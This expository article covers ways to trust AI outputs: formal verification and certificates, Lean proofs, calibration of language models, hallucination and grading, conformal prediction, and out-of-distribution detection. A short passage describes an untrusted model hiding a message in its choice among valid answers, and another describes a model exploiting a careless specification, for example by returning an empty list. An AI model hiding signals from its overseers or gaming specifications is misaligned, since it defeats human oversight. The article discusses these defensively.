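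ARIA has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped funding specialised AI for the project because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work into tools for writing and checking formal models. It later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

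ARIA describes mostly preparatory results. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved and is now developing systems with industrial partners. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theoretical work on languages for world models and specifications, some finished and some continuing. None of this work is a measured guarantee for an AI system operating in the physical world. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and in October 2026 the agency was still accepting proposals to build and verify security-critical software.

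These changes move the first demonstrations into software, where even the critics agree that verification works. They don't show that the original plan was impossible, since ARIA's stated reasons concern the speed of AI progress and international politics. Dalrymple has become less hopeful about timing. In an interview reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he says that the science needed to assume advanced AI systems are reliable probably won't arrive in time, and that controlling the damage is the next best thing.

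### Answers that carry their own evidence

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even small language models are far too large for verification tools. Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid this problem because their framework lets the verifier check an output without examining how the model produced it. In some domains, that check is easy and needs no world model.

Suppose someone asks a model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, and it answers 83 and 97. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers. The factors are a certificate, information that lets a user check an answer without trusting its source. Finding the factors of a number with hundreds of digits can be beyond any known method on ordinary computers, but a laptop can multiply them almost instantly.

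The user doesn't need a test score or any assumption about where the question came from. Even a model that finds the factors only once in 100 independent attempts can be useful, because 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, and the user will recognise it. A tumour classifier that was right once in 100 attempts would be useless, because nobody could tell which label to keep.

A certificate supports only the claim it certifies. Multiplying 83 by 97 doesn't show that either number is prime, so a user who wants the full prime factorisation needs further evidence. If the model finds no factors of a given number, the user learns very little, since that number might be prime or the model might have failed.

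Some claims need a cleverer certificate. Suppose a model answers that the largest whole number dividing both 252 and 198 is 18. A user can easily confirm that 18 divides both, but a larger number might too. The model can rule this out by adding that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Since 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so it can't be larger than 18. Developers can train a model to supply a certificate like this equation by rewarding it only when the certificate passes the check. Ammann points to work by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues on models that prove their own correctness.

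Training of this kind still gives only a statistical expectation of how often the model will produce a valid certificate, and that rate may fall if the questions change. However, a sound checker will not accept a wrong answer to any question. A distribution shift may therefore leave the user with fewer answers and longer waits, but it will not cause the undetected errors that it can cause with the laboratory's classifier.

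Certificates can also cover a system's behaviour over time. Suppose a heating controller at least halves the gap between a room's temperature and its target every minute. The size of the gap is then a certificate that a room within 2 degrees of the target will stay within 2 degrees at every later minute. A verifier only has to check one minute from every possible starting temperature, because each following minute works the same way. Ammann hopes that AI can find such certificates for complicated controllers, where they are much harder to find than to check. This kind of proof again requires a world model, in this case a description of how the room heats and cools.

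A correct answer from an untrusted model might carry a hidden message. If a task has 1,024 acceptable solutions, the model's choice among them can convey up to 10 bits to someone who knows the code. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The model could then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer.

### Proof assistants and verified code

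Most mathematical claims don't have a certificate as short as a pair of factors, but a complete formal proof can serve as one. A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a precise language. Its kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. The search for a proof can involve guesswork, neural networks and thousands of failures, since only the finished proof has to pass this check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be just a few hundred lines of code written by people.

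This largely answers De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's objection, because readers can examine the kernel once and then use it for every proof. A faulty kernel could still accept a false theorem, but many people have reason to look for such faults, and a second checker can examine the same proof.

An AI system can also write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating old software from the programming language C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. The proof covers every permitted input, so a model can't pass the proof checker with code that works only on the test cases.

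It can still exploit a careless specification. Suppose someone asks for a verified sorting program but forgets to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would then meet the specification, and a proof assistant would accept the proof. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with particular care.

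### 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, many of them with proofs in Lean. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided the kernel is sound and the computer ran it correctly. A reader then doesn't have to check the proof for gaps or consider the model's habits, its training, or OpenAI's commercial interest in the result.

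A reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Mathematical terms often rest on long chains of definitions, and a small error in any of them can change a theorem. An extra condition can even leave the theorem with nothing to apply to. For example, any claim about all even prime numbers greater than 2 is true, because there are none. The kernel would accept a proof of such a claim without flagging it as trivial. A specialist has to compare the formal definitions with the intended ones, although this usually takes much less work than checking the whole proof. The kernel's check also doesn't show whether a result is new or interesting.

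The manuscripts without formal proofs need the slower scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. Hundreds of papers at once could easily overwhelm the few people able to read them. The success of the formalised results is weak evidence about the others, because the results with Lean proofs might be the ones that were easiest to formalise or most likely to be right. Trusting an unformalised result because the same model wrote many correct ones is an inductive inference, like trusting the tumour classifier's next label.

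### Is a computer proof known a priori?

Philosophers have argued about computer proofs since Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken used a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accept such a proof rely partly on empirical evidence, because they haven't followed every step themselves and must trust that a physical machine worked correctly, much as a scientist trusts an instrument.

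Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that knowledge gained from a computer proof can still be a priori. His argument depends on distinguishing a reason from the way people get access to it. A student uses her eyes to read a proof in a textbook, but the proof justifies her belief, not the appearance of the ink. Likewise, someone working through a long calculation relies on memory for the earlier steps, but that does not make the calculation an experiment. Burge's defenders can treat a computer's output the same way, as a means of passing on a result of reasoning.

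The comparison is less convincing when a user has never seen any of the reasoning. She will probably justify her belief in the theorem by saying that the kernel is well tested and the hardware reliable, which are both empirical claims. But a mathematician who cites a colleague's theorem without reading its proof is in a similar position, as are most people who use published mathematics. If knowledge from computer proofs is empirical by Tymoczko's argument, then much of what mathematicians know seems to be empirical too.

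A theorem can be a priori even if a particular user knows it only empirically. When deciding whether to rely on a proof, the size of the remaining risk matters more than how that risk is classified. Running two separate checkers on different machines can make an undetected error very unlikely, though their failures may not be independent, as with separately written versions of a program.

### Outputs without a checker

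Certificates work only when someone can state exactly what makes an answer correct and can check an answer without already knowing the correct one. Most requests to models don't meet these conditions. There is no formal definition of a good summary, a faithful translation or sound advice about a job offer. Software can confirm that a document cited by a chatbot exists and contains a quoted sentence, but it generally can't confirm that the sentence supports the chatbot's conclusion.

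Other outputs have a clear standard but can't be checked against it in time. People can check a forecast of tomorrow's rainfall only after they have decided whether to water their crops. A proof that the forecasting program did its calculations correctly would not show whether its equations and measurements describe tomorrow's weather.

The tumour classifier has a similar problem. It could highlight the cells that led to its label for a pathologist to check. If she sees tumour cells, they work rather like a certificate. But a label of "no tumour" means that the whole central square of the patch is free of tumour cells, and highlighting some of the cells can't show that. She would have to examine the whole square herself, which is the work the laboratory bought the software to avoid.

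## What do calibrated probabilities and prediction sets promise?

Nobody can prove that the laboratory's classifier has labelled a new patch correctly, but the classifier can attach a probability to each label. Other methods give a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Either can help a pathologist focus on the doubtful patches, provided the probabilities match how often the labels are correct and the sets contain the correct label as often as claimed.

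### Calibration and its measurement

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of all the patches to which a calibrated classifier gives an 80% chance of tumour, 80% contain tumour. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the same property for a model that states a confidence *C* in each answer:

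P(the answer is correct | *C*) = *C*.

Developers usually measure miscalibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Suppose a classifier labels 600 patches with about 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, then labels 400 with about 70% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points. The result depends on the choice of bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin.

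A perfectly calibrated program can still be useless. If 5 patches in 100 contain tumour, a program that states a 5% chance of tumour for every patch has an ECE of zero, but it does not help the pathologist decide where to look. Useful probabilities must also discriminate, meaning they are higher for patches with tumour than for patches without.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected penalty for stating *p* is

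(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster therefore does best by stating the true chance. The program that always states 5% scores 0.0475, and one that identified every tumour with certainty would score 0.

Neural networks are often overconfident, and in 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed a simple correction called temperature scaling. A classifier usually computes probabilities by raising e to the power of each label's score and dividing each result by their total. Temperature scaling first divides all the scores by a single number *T*. Scores of 3 for "tumour" and 0 for "no tumour" give a tumour probability of about 95% without scaling and 82% with *T* = 2. Developers choose the *T* that gives the best probabilities on labelled cases held out from training. Scaling keeps the labels in the same order, so it doesn't change accuracy. *Uncertainty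 quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still lists the method as the baseline for correcting probabilities after training.

The correction becomes less reliable the more later cases differ from the held-out ones. If a new stain makes the classifier wrong more often without making it less confident, the old value of *T* will leave it overconfident. A single *T* also can't correct a classifier that is overconfident at one hospital and underconfident at another.

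### How well do language models know what they know?

Developers can use a language model's next-word probabilities to calculate how probable its answer was. Companies often don't reveal these probabilities for commercial models, but users can ask the model to state its confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which models trained further on human feedback stated confidences that were more reliable than the underlying probabilities.

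ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and requested a confidence with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time.

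A score above 0.1875 doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that gets 70% of answers right and assigns each answer a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21. A calibrated forecaster's expected score cannot exceed 0.25, however, so the 0.367 of the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, indicates serious miscalibration. The human volunteer answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but got almost the same Brier score by being much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

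Calibration also varies with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Lowering every stated confidence would worsen the underconfidence on easy tasks. A model that is calibrated over a mixture of easy and hard questions will become overconfident if its users start asking harder ones, even if it answers each kind as before.

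Unsolved problems are an extreme case. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. They later excluded 13, mostly because they had already been solved or weren't clearly stated. The model's average stated probability for the other 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 51 percentage points, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

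The probabilities still helped to rank the conjectures. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. These figures are uncertain because the model solved only nine conjectures, some with linked proofs.

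The model chose its own problems, but that doesn't explain its overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster remains calibrated when we look only at its forecasts above 50%. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the overconfidence came from the problems being new, since Khaitan and colleagues didn't run the same test on familiar ones.

### Calibration, grading and hallucination

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they confidently state plausible falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to calibration in the first stage of training and to grading in the later stages.

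The first stage produces a base model, which imitates a large body of text. Suppose that every birthday given in the text is correct, and that the text sometimes describes a birthday as unknown. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't infer one it hasn't seen. But to imitate the text well, it must state birthdays about as often as the text does, even for people who never appeared in its training data. Each guess about such a person has about one chance in 365 of being right.

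The number of such guesses depends on how many facts appear only once. The share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays are stated only once, about 20% of further statements will be about someone new, and the model will get nearly all of those wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some small terms from the 20%. With 100 million training examples, it gives an error rate of at least about 18% minus δ, with 99% probability.

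Here δ measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training distribution and the share of the model's own output to which the model assigns more than a certain probability. Training pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise the model could imitate the training text better by scaling those probabilities up or down. A more general version of the theorem covers errors of every kind. It shows that if a model's probabilities do not separate true statements from random false ones well, the model must also produce many false statements, unless δ is large.

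δ does not measure whether a model's stated confidence is accurate. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question about birthdays would have a large δ, because it would no longer imitate its training text, but any confidence it stated could still be accurate. The title of an earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), is therefore easy to misread. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up a fixed set of facts, did sums with a calculator and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

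Most people use models that have had further training, which can reduce hallucination but disturb calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions, in which the base model was well calibrated and the model with further training was less so. They blame the remaining hallucinations largely on benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

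They propose telling models a confidence target *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* exceeds 75%. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which corresponds to a target of 67%.) *Nature* published a version of the argument in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

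*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can reproduce common human misconceptions, so not every wrong answer is a guess. If a model gives a popular myth a 95% chance of being true, a penalty for errors won't stop it from repeating the myth. Kalai and colleagues accept that false statements in training text are a separate cause of error. New grading rules also help only if a model's confidence is informative. A model as overconfident as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was about its conjectures would keep answering when it should abstain.

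The evidence that grading affects behaviour is also weaker than the theorem about base models. Guessing certainly raises a score when wrong answers aren't penalised, but the 2025 paper supports its claim about actual training with a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment in which new grading rules reduced hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, correctly states that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but a model that abstains from every difficult question is not much more useful than a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

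### A prediction set from 99 cases

Developers have to measure whether a model is calibrated, and they may find that it isn't. Conformal prediction can turn even badly calibrated probabilities into sets of labels that contain the correct label with a guaranteed probability, called coverage. The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs only a trained model and some labelled cases held out from its training.

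Suppose a hospital has a classifier that sorts patches of colon tissue into nine types and wants 90% coverage. It sets aside 99 labelled patches and computes a score for each, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a high score means the classifier did badly. It then uses the 90th smallest score as its threshold.

When a new patch arrives, the hospital doesn't know the correct label, so it computes a score for each of the nine labels. The prediction set contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. A patch with probabilities of 55% for normal colon lining, 30% for cancer-associated tissue and 15% split among the other seven labels gets a set of two labels, a sign that the pathologist should look more closely. A patch with a 97% probability for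 one label gets a set containing only that label.

Exchangeability is the only assumption needed to prove coverage. The hospital can't see the score of the new patch's correct label, but together with the 99 known scores it makes 100. The classifier was fixed before anyone looked at these 100 patches, so if the patches are exchangeable, their scores are too. Ignoring ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest.

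If the new score is among the 90 smallest, at most 89 known scores lie below it, so it can't exceed the 90th smallest known score, and the set contains the correct label. If it ranks 91st or higher, at least 90 known scores lie below it, and the set leaves the correct label out. The chance that the set contains the correct label is therefore exactly 90 in 100 without ties, and ties can only increase it. With *n* calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the hospital takes the score whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that rank exceeds *n*, the set has to include every label.

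The proof holds for a classifier of any quality. If its probabilities were random noise, the sets would still cover the correct label 90% of the time, but they would contain about eight of the nine labels on average. The hospital has to judge from the size of the sets whether the guarantee is useful.

### An average over patients

The 90% coverage is an average over patients. If the sets contain the correct label for 95% of patches from nine in ten patients and only 45% of patches from the rest, the average is still 90%.

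A patient would prefer a guarantee of 90% coverage for patches exactly like hers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes such guarantees as known to be impossible without assumptions about the distribution. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) states that, for numerical predictions, any method that guaranteed coverage for every input, whatever the distribution, would have to give an infinitely wide interval.

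The reason is that 99 patches almost certainly include none like a given rare one. Suppose two worlds differ only in the correct label for one kind of patch, which makes up a billionth of all cases. The hospital's calibration data will almost certainly be the same in both worlds, and so will the resulting sets. But the guarantee requires the sets for that patch to contain the correct label 90% of the time in each world, and the correct labels differ. The same argument applies to all nine labels, so each must appear in the set for that patch about 90% of the time, and the pathologist learns almost nothing from it. The theorem assumes that no exact input has a positive probability of recurring, which is close enough to the truth for images.

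Barber and colleagues studied weaker guarantees that might still be useful. For instance, the hospital might want 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of its patients, without having to name the groups. It can get this by aiming for 99% coverage overall, because even if all the errors fell within one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of it. But 99% coverage requires much larger prediction sets, and according to *Conditional predictive inference with L<sup>k</sup>-coverage control* (2025), Barber and colleagues showed that even relaxed aims are inherently difficult.

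Groups that the hospital can name in advance are much easier to protect. If the hospital collects 99 calibration patches from each of five age groups and computes a separate threshold for each, the ranking argument applies within every group, and each gets 90% coverage. The hospital can do the same for labels. A threshold computed only from patches with tumour ensures that "tumour" appears in the sets for 90% of such patches. However, each group needs its own calibration cases, which may be hard to find for a rare disease, and the method doesn't protect a group that nobody thought of.

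Other methods aim for good coverage across inputs without guaranteeing it. Azizi and colleagues, for example, build intervals that widen both where training data are sparse and where outcomes are naturally variable. Across 17 datasets, these intervals had the same overall coverage as those from two methods that each use only one kind of uncertainty, but were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower. Azizi and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target for each input, but only as the data grow without limit and if the underlying models converge on the truth.

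### An average over calibration sets

The guarantee also averages over all the sets of 99 calibration patches that the hospital might have drawn. But the hospital draws only one set, computes one threshold and uses it for months. If the patches in that set are unusually easy, the threshold will be too low and the prediction sets will miss the correct label too often throughout that time.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured this effect with a classifier of nine types of colon tissue. They trained it on 10,000 patches, calibrated it repeatedly on small separate sets, and checked each threshold on further patches. Average coverage was above the 90% target, as the theory requires. But when the calibration sets had only 10 patches, 19% of them gave coverage below 85%. These shortfalls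 disappeared only with sets of 200 patches.

The experiment's results agree with a less familiar guarantee that Kladny and colleagues also discuss, which applies to a single calibration set. With 10 patches, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of the distribution, which has a probability of at most 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or about 20%. The corresponding upper bounds are 11% for 50 patches, 6% for 99 and 1.5% for 200. The hospital would need about 650 patches to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 88%.

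The hospital can also raise the threshold from the 90th smallest of 99 scores to the 95th. It can then be about 97% confident that the threshold gives at least 90% coverage, but the prediction sets will be larger. With fewer than 29 patches, it can't reach 95% confidence even if it uses the highest score as the threshold. Kladny and colleagues consider the guarantee for a single calibration set practically useful only when that set is very large. This seems too pessimistic for a hospital that can label a few hundred independent cases, though 99 patches from three patients don't count as 99 independent cases.

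Another approach, full conformal prediction, uses the labelled cases more efficiently by using all of them for both fitting and calibration, but it has to refit the model for every possible label of every new case. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) reduces this work by first ruling out unlikely labels with a quick conformal method, then running the full method on the rest. The permitted error rates of the two steps add up, so 0.5% for the first and 9.5% for the second still give 90% coverage. On a dataset with 1,000 labels, the extra work took about 30 milliseconds per image, and coverage varied less than with split conformal prediction.

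### Reweighting for a known shift

The ranking argument fails if new patches come from a different distribution, but the method can be adapted to covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a version that weights each calibration case by its input's probability in use divided by that input's probability in the calibration data.

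Suppose 5% of the hospital's calibration patches come from a new scanner that will soon supply half of all patches. A patch from the new scanner gets a weight of 50/5 = 10, and one from the old scanner a weight of 50/95, or about 0.53. The hospital sorts the calibration scores and adds up the weights of their patches, starting from the lowest score, until the sum is at least 90% of the total weight of all the calibration patches and the new patch. The score where it stops is the threshold. If the new scanner's patches are harder, the threshold rises. The proof is similar to the earlier one, except that the chance of the new score taking each place is now proportional to the weights.

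Reweighting makes coverage more variable, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns, because a few cases carry most of the weight. By a common rule of thumb, 100 calibration patches weighted this way are worth only about 19 ordinary ones. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives ways to allow for this variation by setting a higher coverage target at the start.

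The hospital must also know the weights, a requirement that *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls the key assumption. The hospital can estimate them by comparing its calibration patches with unlabelled patches from use, but it has no such patches before use, so it has to forecast the new mixture. The method also requires that every kind of input that occurs in use could also have occurred in the calibration data. If none of the calibration patches came from the new scanner, weighting them could not correct for the gap.

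Finally, the relation between inputs and labels must stay the same. This is plausible when only the mixture of scanners changes, because the same image would still show the same tissue. The assumption was false for the models that relied on early COVID-19 symptoms. A hospital can't detect such a change from unlabelled cases. A related method handles label shift, in which a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. A hospital must know which kind of shift it faces to choose the right weights.

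### Knowing that cases will be exchangeable

Sometimes a hospital can ensure exchangeability before it uses any predictions. Suppose it has 100,000 unlabelled patches in storage and wants the classifier to sort them. It can draw 99 at random, have pathologists label them, and compute the threshold. The random draw makes those 99 patches exchangeable with any other patch drawn at random from the store. The guarantee then depends only on the draw being random and the labels being correct.

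Patients who haven't yet arrived can't be part of such a draw. *KMM-CP* (2026), a paper on estimating the weights for covariate shift, calls exchangeability between calibration and test data "rarely realistic in practice". A hospital can check whether coverage held in the past by computing thresholds from each year's patches and measuring their coverage on the next year's. If coverage has stayed near 90% for ten years, through several changes of stain, the hospital has good reason to expect the same next year, but that expectation is an inference from past cases that the ranking proof doesn't support. Some conformal methods adjust the threshold or raise an alarm when coverage drifts, but they need data from actual use and, usually, the correct labels for those data.

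## Can a system recognise inputs its evidence does not cover?

Test scores and conformal coverage apply to patches like the ones the laboratory collected. If software could recognise all other patches, the laboratory could send those to a pathologist and claim its guarantee for the rest. An out-of-distribution detector is a program meant to do this by flagging foreign inputs, those drawn from a different distribution than the training data, and letting familiar ones through.

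Even with a detector, the guarantee carries over only if the patches the detector accepts in use follow the same distribution as the test patches it accepted. Suppose the detector accepts most of the test patches, and the classifier labels 97% of those correctly. Accuracy in use could be lower if the detector accepts some foreign patches, or if the familiar patches include a larger share of difficult ones. A detector that examines one patch at a time has no basis for flagging the second change, because each patch is still familiar.

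### New conditions and new classes

Researchers distinguish covariate shift, such as a new stain that does not change the correct labels, from semantic shift, in which inputs belong to classes the model has no label for. For example, if a classifier of nine types of colon tissue receives a tenth type, any label it assigns will be wrong.

Under a covariate shift, the model may still be right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a set of small photographs in three steps. A classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. The photographs did not become out-of-distribution at any obvious step, and a detector that rejected them all after the first step would discard about four correct labels for every wrong one. A hospital that starts using a new stain on its slides would usually prefer a classifier that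 still labels them accurately to a detector that rejects them all.

### Three ways to score an input

The simplest detector flags an input if its maximum softmax probability is low. This is the highest probability the classifier gives to any label, and it measures the classifier's uncertainty about which of its own labels to choose.

Other detectors look at features, the list of numbers that a network computes from an input just before it scores the labels. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. For each class, the developer calculates the average μ of the training features, along with a matrix Σ that describes how they vary. The distance of an input with features *z* from that class is

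(*z* − μ)<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>(*z* − μ),

and the detector flags inputs that are far from every class. Suppose there are two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. An input that is 2 units from the average on the first feature gets a distance of (2/4)² = 0.25, while one that is 2 units away on the second gets (2/0.5)² = 16. The detector therefore measures how unusual an input's features are, given how much each normally varies.

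A density model estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, and a detector flags the improbable ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can mislead, with an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The inputs 2 and −2 are equally improbable under the familiar curve, so they get the same score. But 2 is about seven times more probable under the foreign curve than under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less probable. Calculating these ratios requires knowing the foreign distribution.

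Each detector gives an input a score, and the laboratory must choose a threshold for raising an alarm. Researchers usually compare detectors across all thresholds by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of foreign inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake. The AUROC equals the probability that a random foreign input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

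An AUROC far below 0.5 suggests a faulty test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) got 0.326 on scanned documents when memos served as the foreign class. The training data included memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. Removing memos from the training data raised the AUROC to 0.911. A check for this mistake on 24 standard pairs of datasets flagged only one, which Balachandran attributes to those two datasets being hard to tell apart.

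### Unusual is not the same as foreign

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers cannot be reliable, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. They trained a small network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', since features that distinguish a cat from an aeroplane or a truck need not distinguish it from a dog. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537.

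Confidence can fail in the same way. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks almost as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Detectors based on confidence can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones when the familiar inputs are ambiguous. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 categories, show several objects, so a classifier may reasonably have low confidence in any one label. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based detectors distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

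To find out how much of the problem comes from the features, they trained a simple linear classifier, which they call an oracle, for each of four networks trained on ImageNet. They trained it on the network's features for both familiar and foreign images, then tested it on further images of both kinds. The oracle had an advantage over a real detector, which has no foreign examples to learn from, but it still could not cleanly separate the harder foreign images from familiar ones.

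Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the same features. This claim is too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and a more flexible one might do better. Still, if a linear classifier fails even with foreign examples to learn from, detecting foreign inputs without them is hard.

A second version of the experiment showed that detectors also fail to use some of the information in the features. Li and colleagues used the foreign images to choose the combinations of features that best distinguished them, then calculated the Mahalanobis distance from those combinations alone. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that helped with one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer could not choose them in advance. Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 tests on documents, text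 and images. A classifier with access to foreign examples separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

### Larger models, ensembles and practice outliers

Detection works better with larger models. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the maximum softmax probability missed 71% of foreign texture images with a small network and 48% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet images. Its average miss rate across 14 models and three foreign datasets was 66.5%. For ViT-G/14, the oracle's AUROC on the hardest foreign dataset was still below 0.95, and the best real detector's was lower.

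An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks. If they disagree on an input, this suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as more training data of the same kind is added. With unlimited data, the networks might agree about everything, even inputs unlike any they were trained on. Their experiment used a related statistical method on the last layer of one network, with three classes of photograph. As the training set grew, the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single model. This supports the objection but does not show how quickly a real ensemble would become less useful.

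A third remedy is to train on known outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) trained a detector with photographs of food as the outliers and reported that it generalised well to other outlier images. Li and colleagues found that training a classifier to be unsure about outliers improved detection of most new classes. But it did not help with handwritten digits, and it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes seen under changed conditions. A hospital would want the classifier to keep working under those conditions.

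Another method adds an "anything else" class. In one test, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then detected bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Training on such examples therefore helps most when a developer can predict what the foreign inputs will look like.

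### The case for detectors

The best results in favour of detection come from large pretrained models used without fine-tuning. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested 59 combinations of models and tasks in vision and language. They fitted detectors to the models' features for familiar inputs, without labels. With DINOv3-L, a large image model, one detector reached an AUROC of 94.3% when the familiar images came from 100 categories and the unfamiliar ones from ten similar categories. As models grew, the choice of detector mattered less, and a simple Mahalanobis distance became about as good as a more elaborate method.

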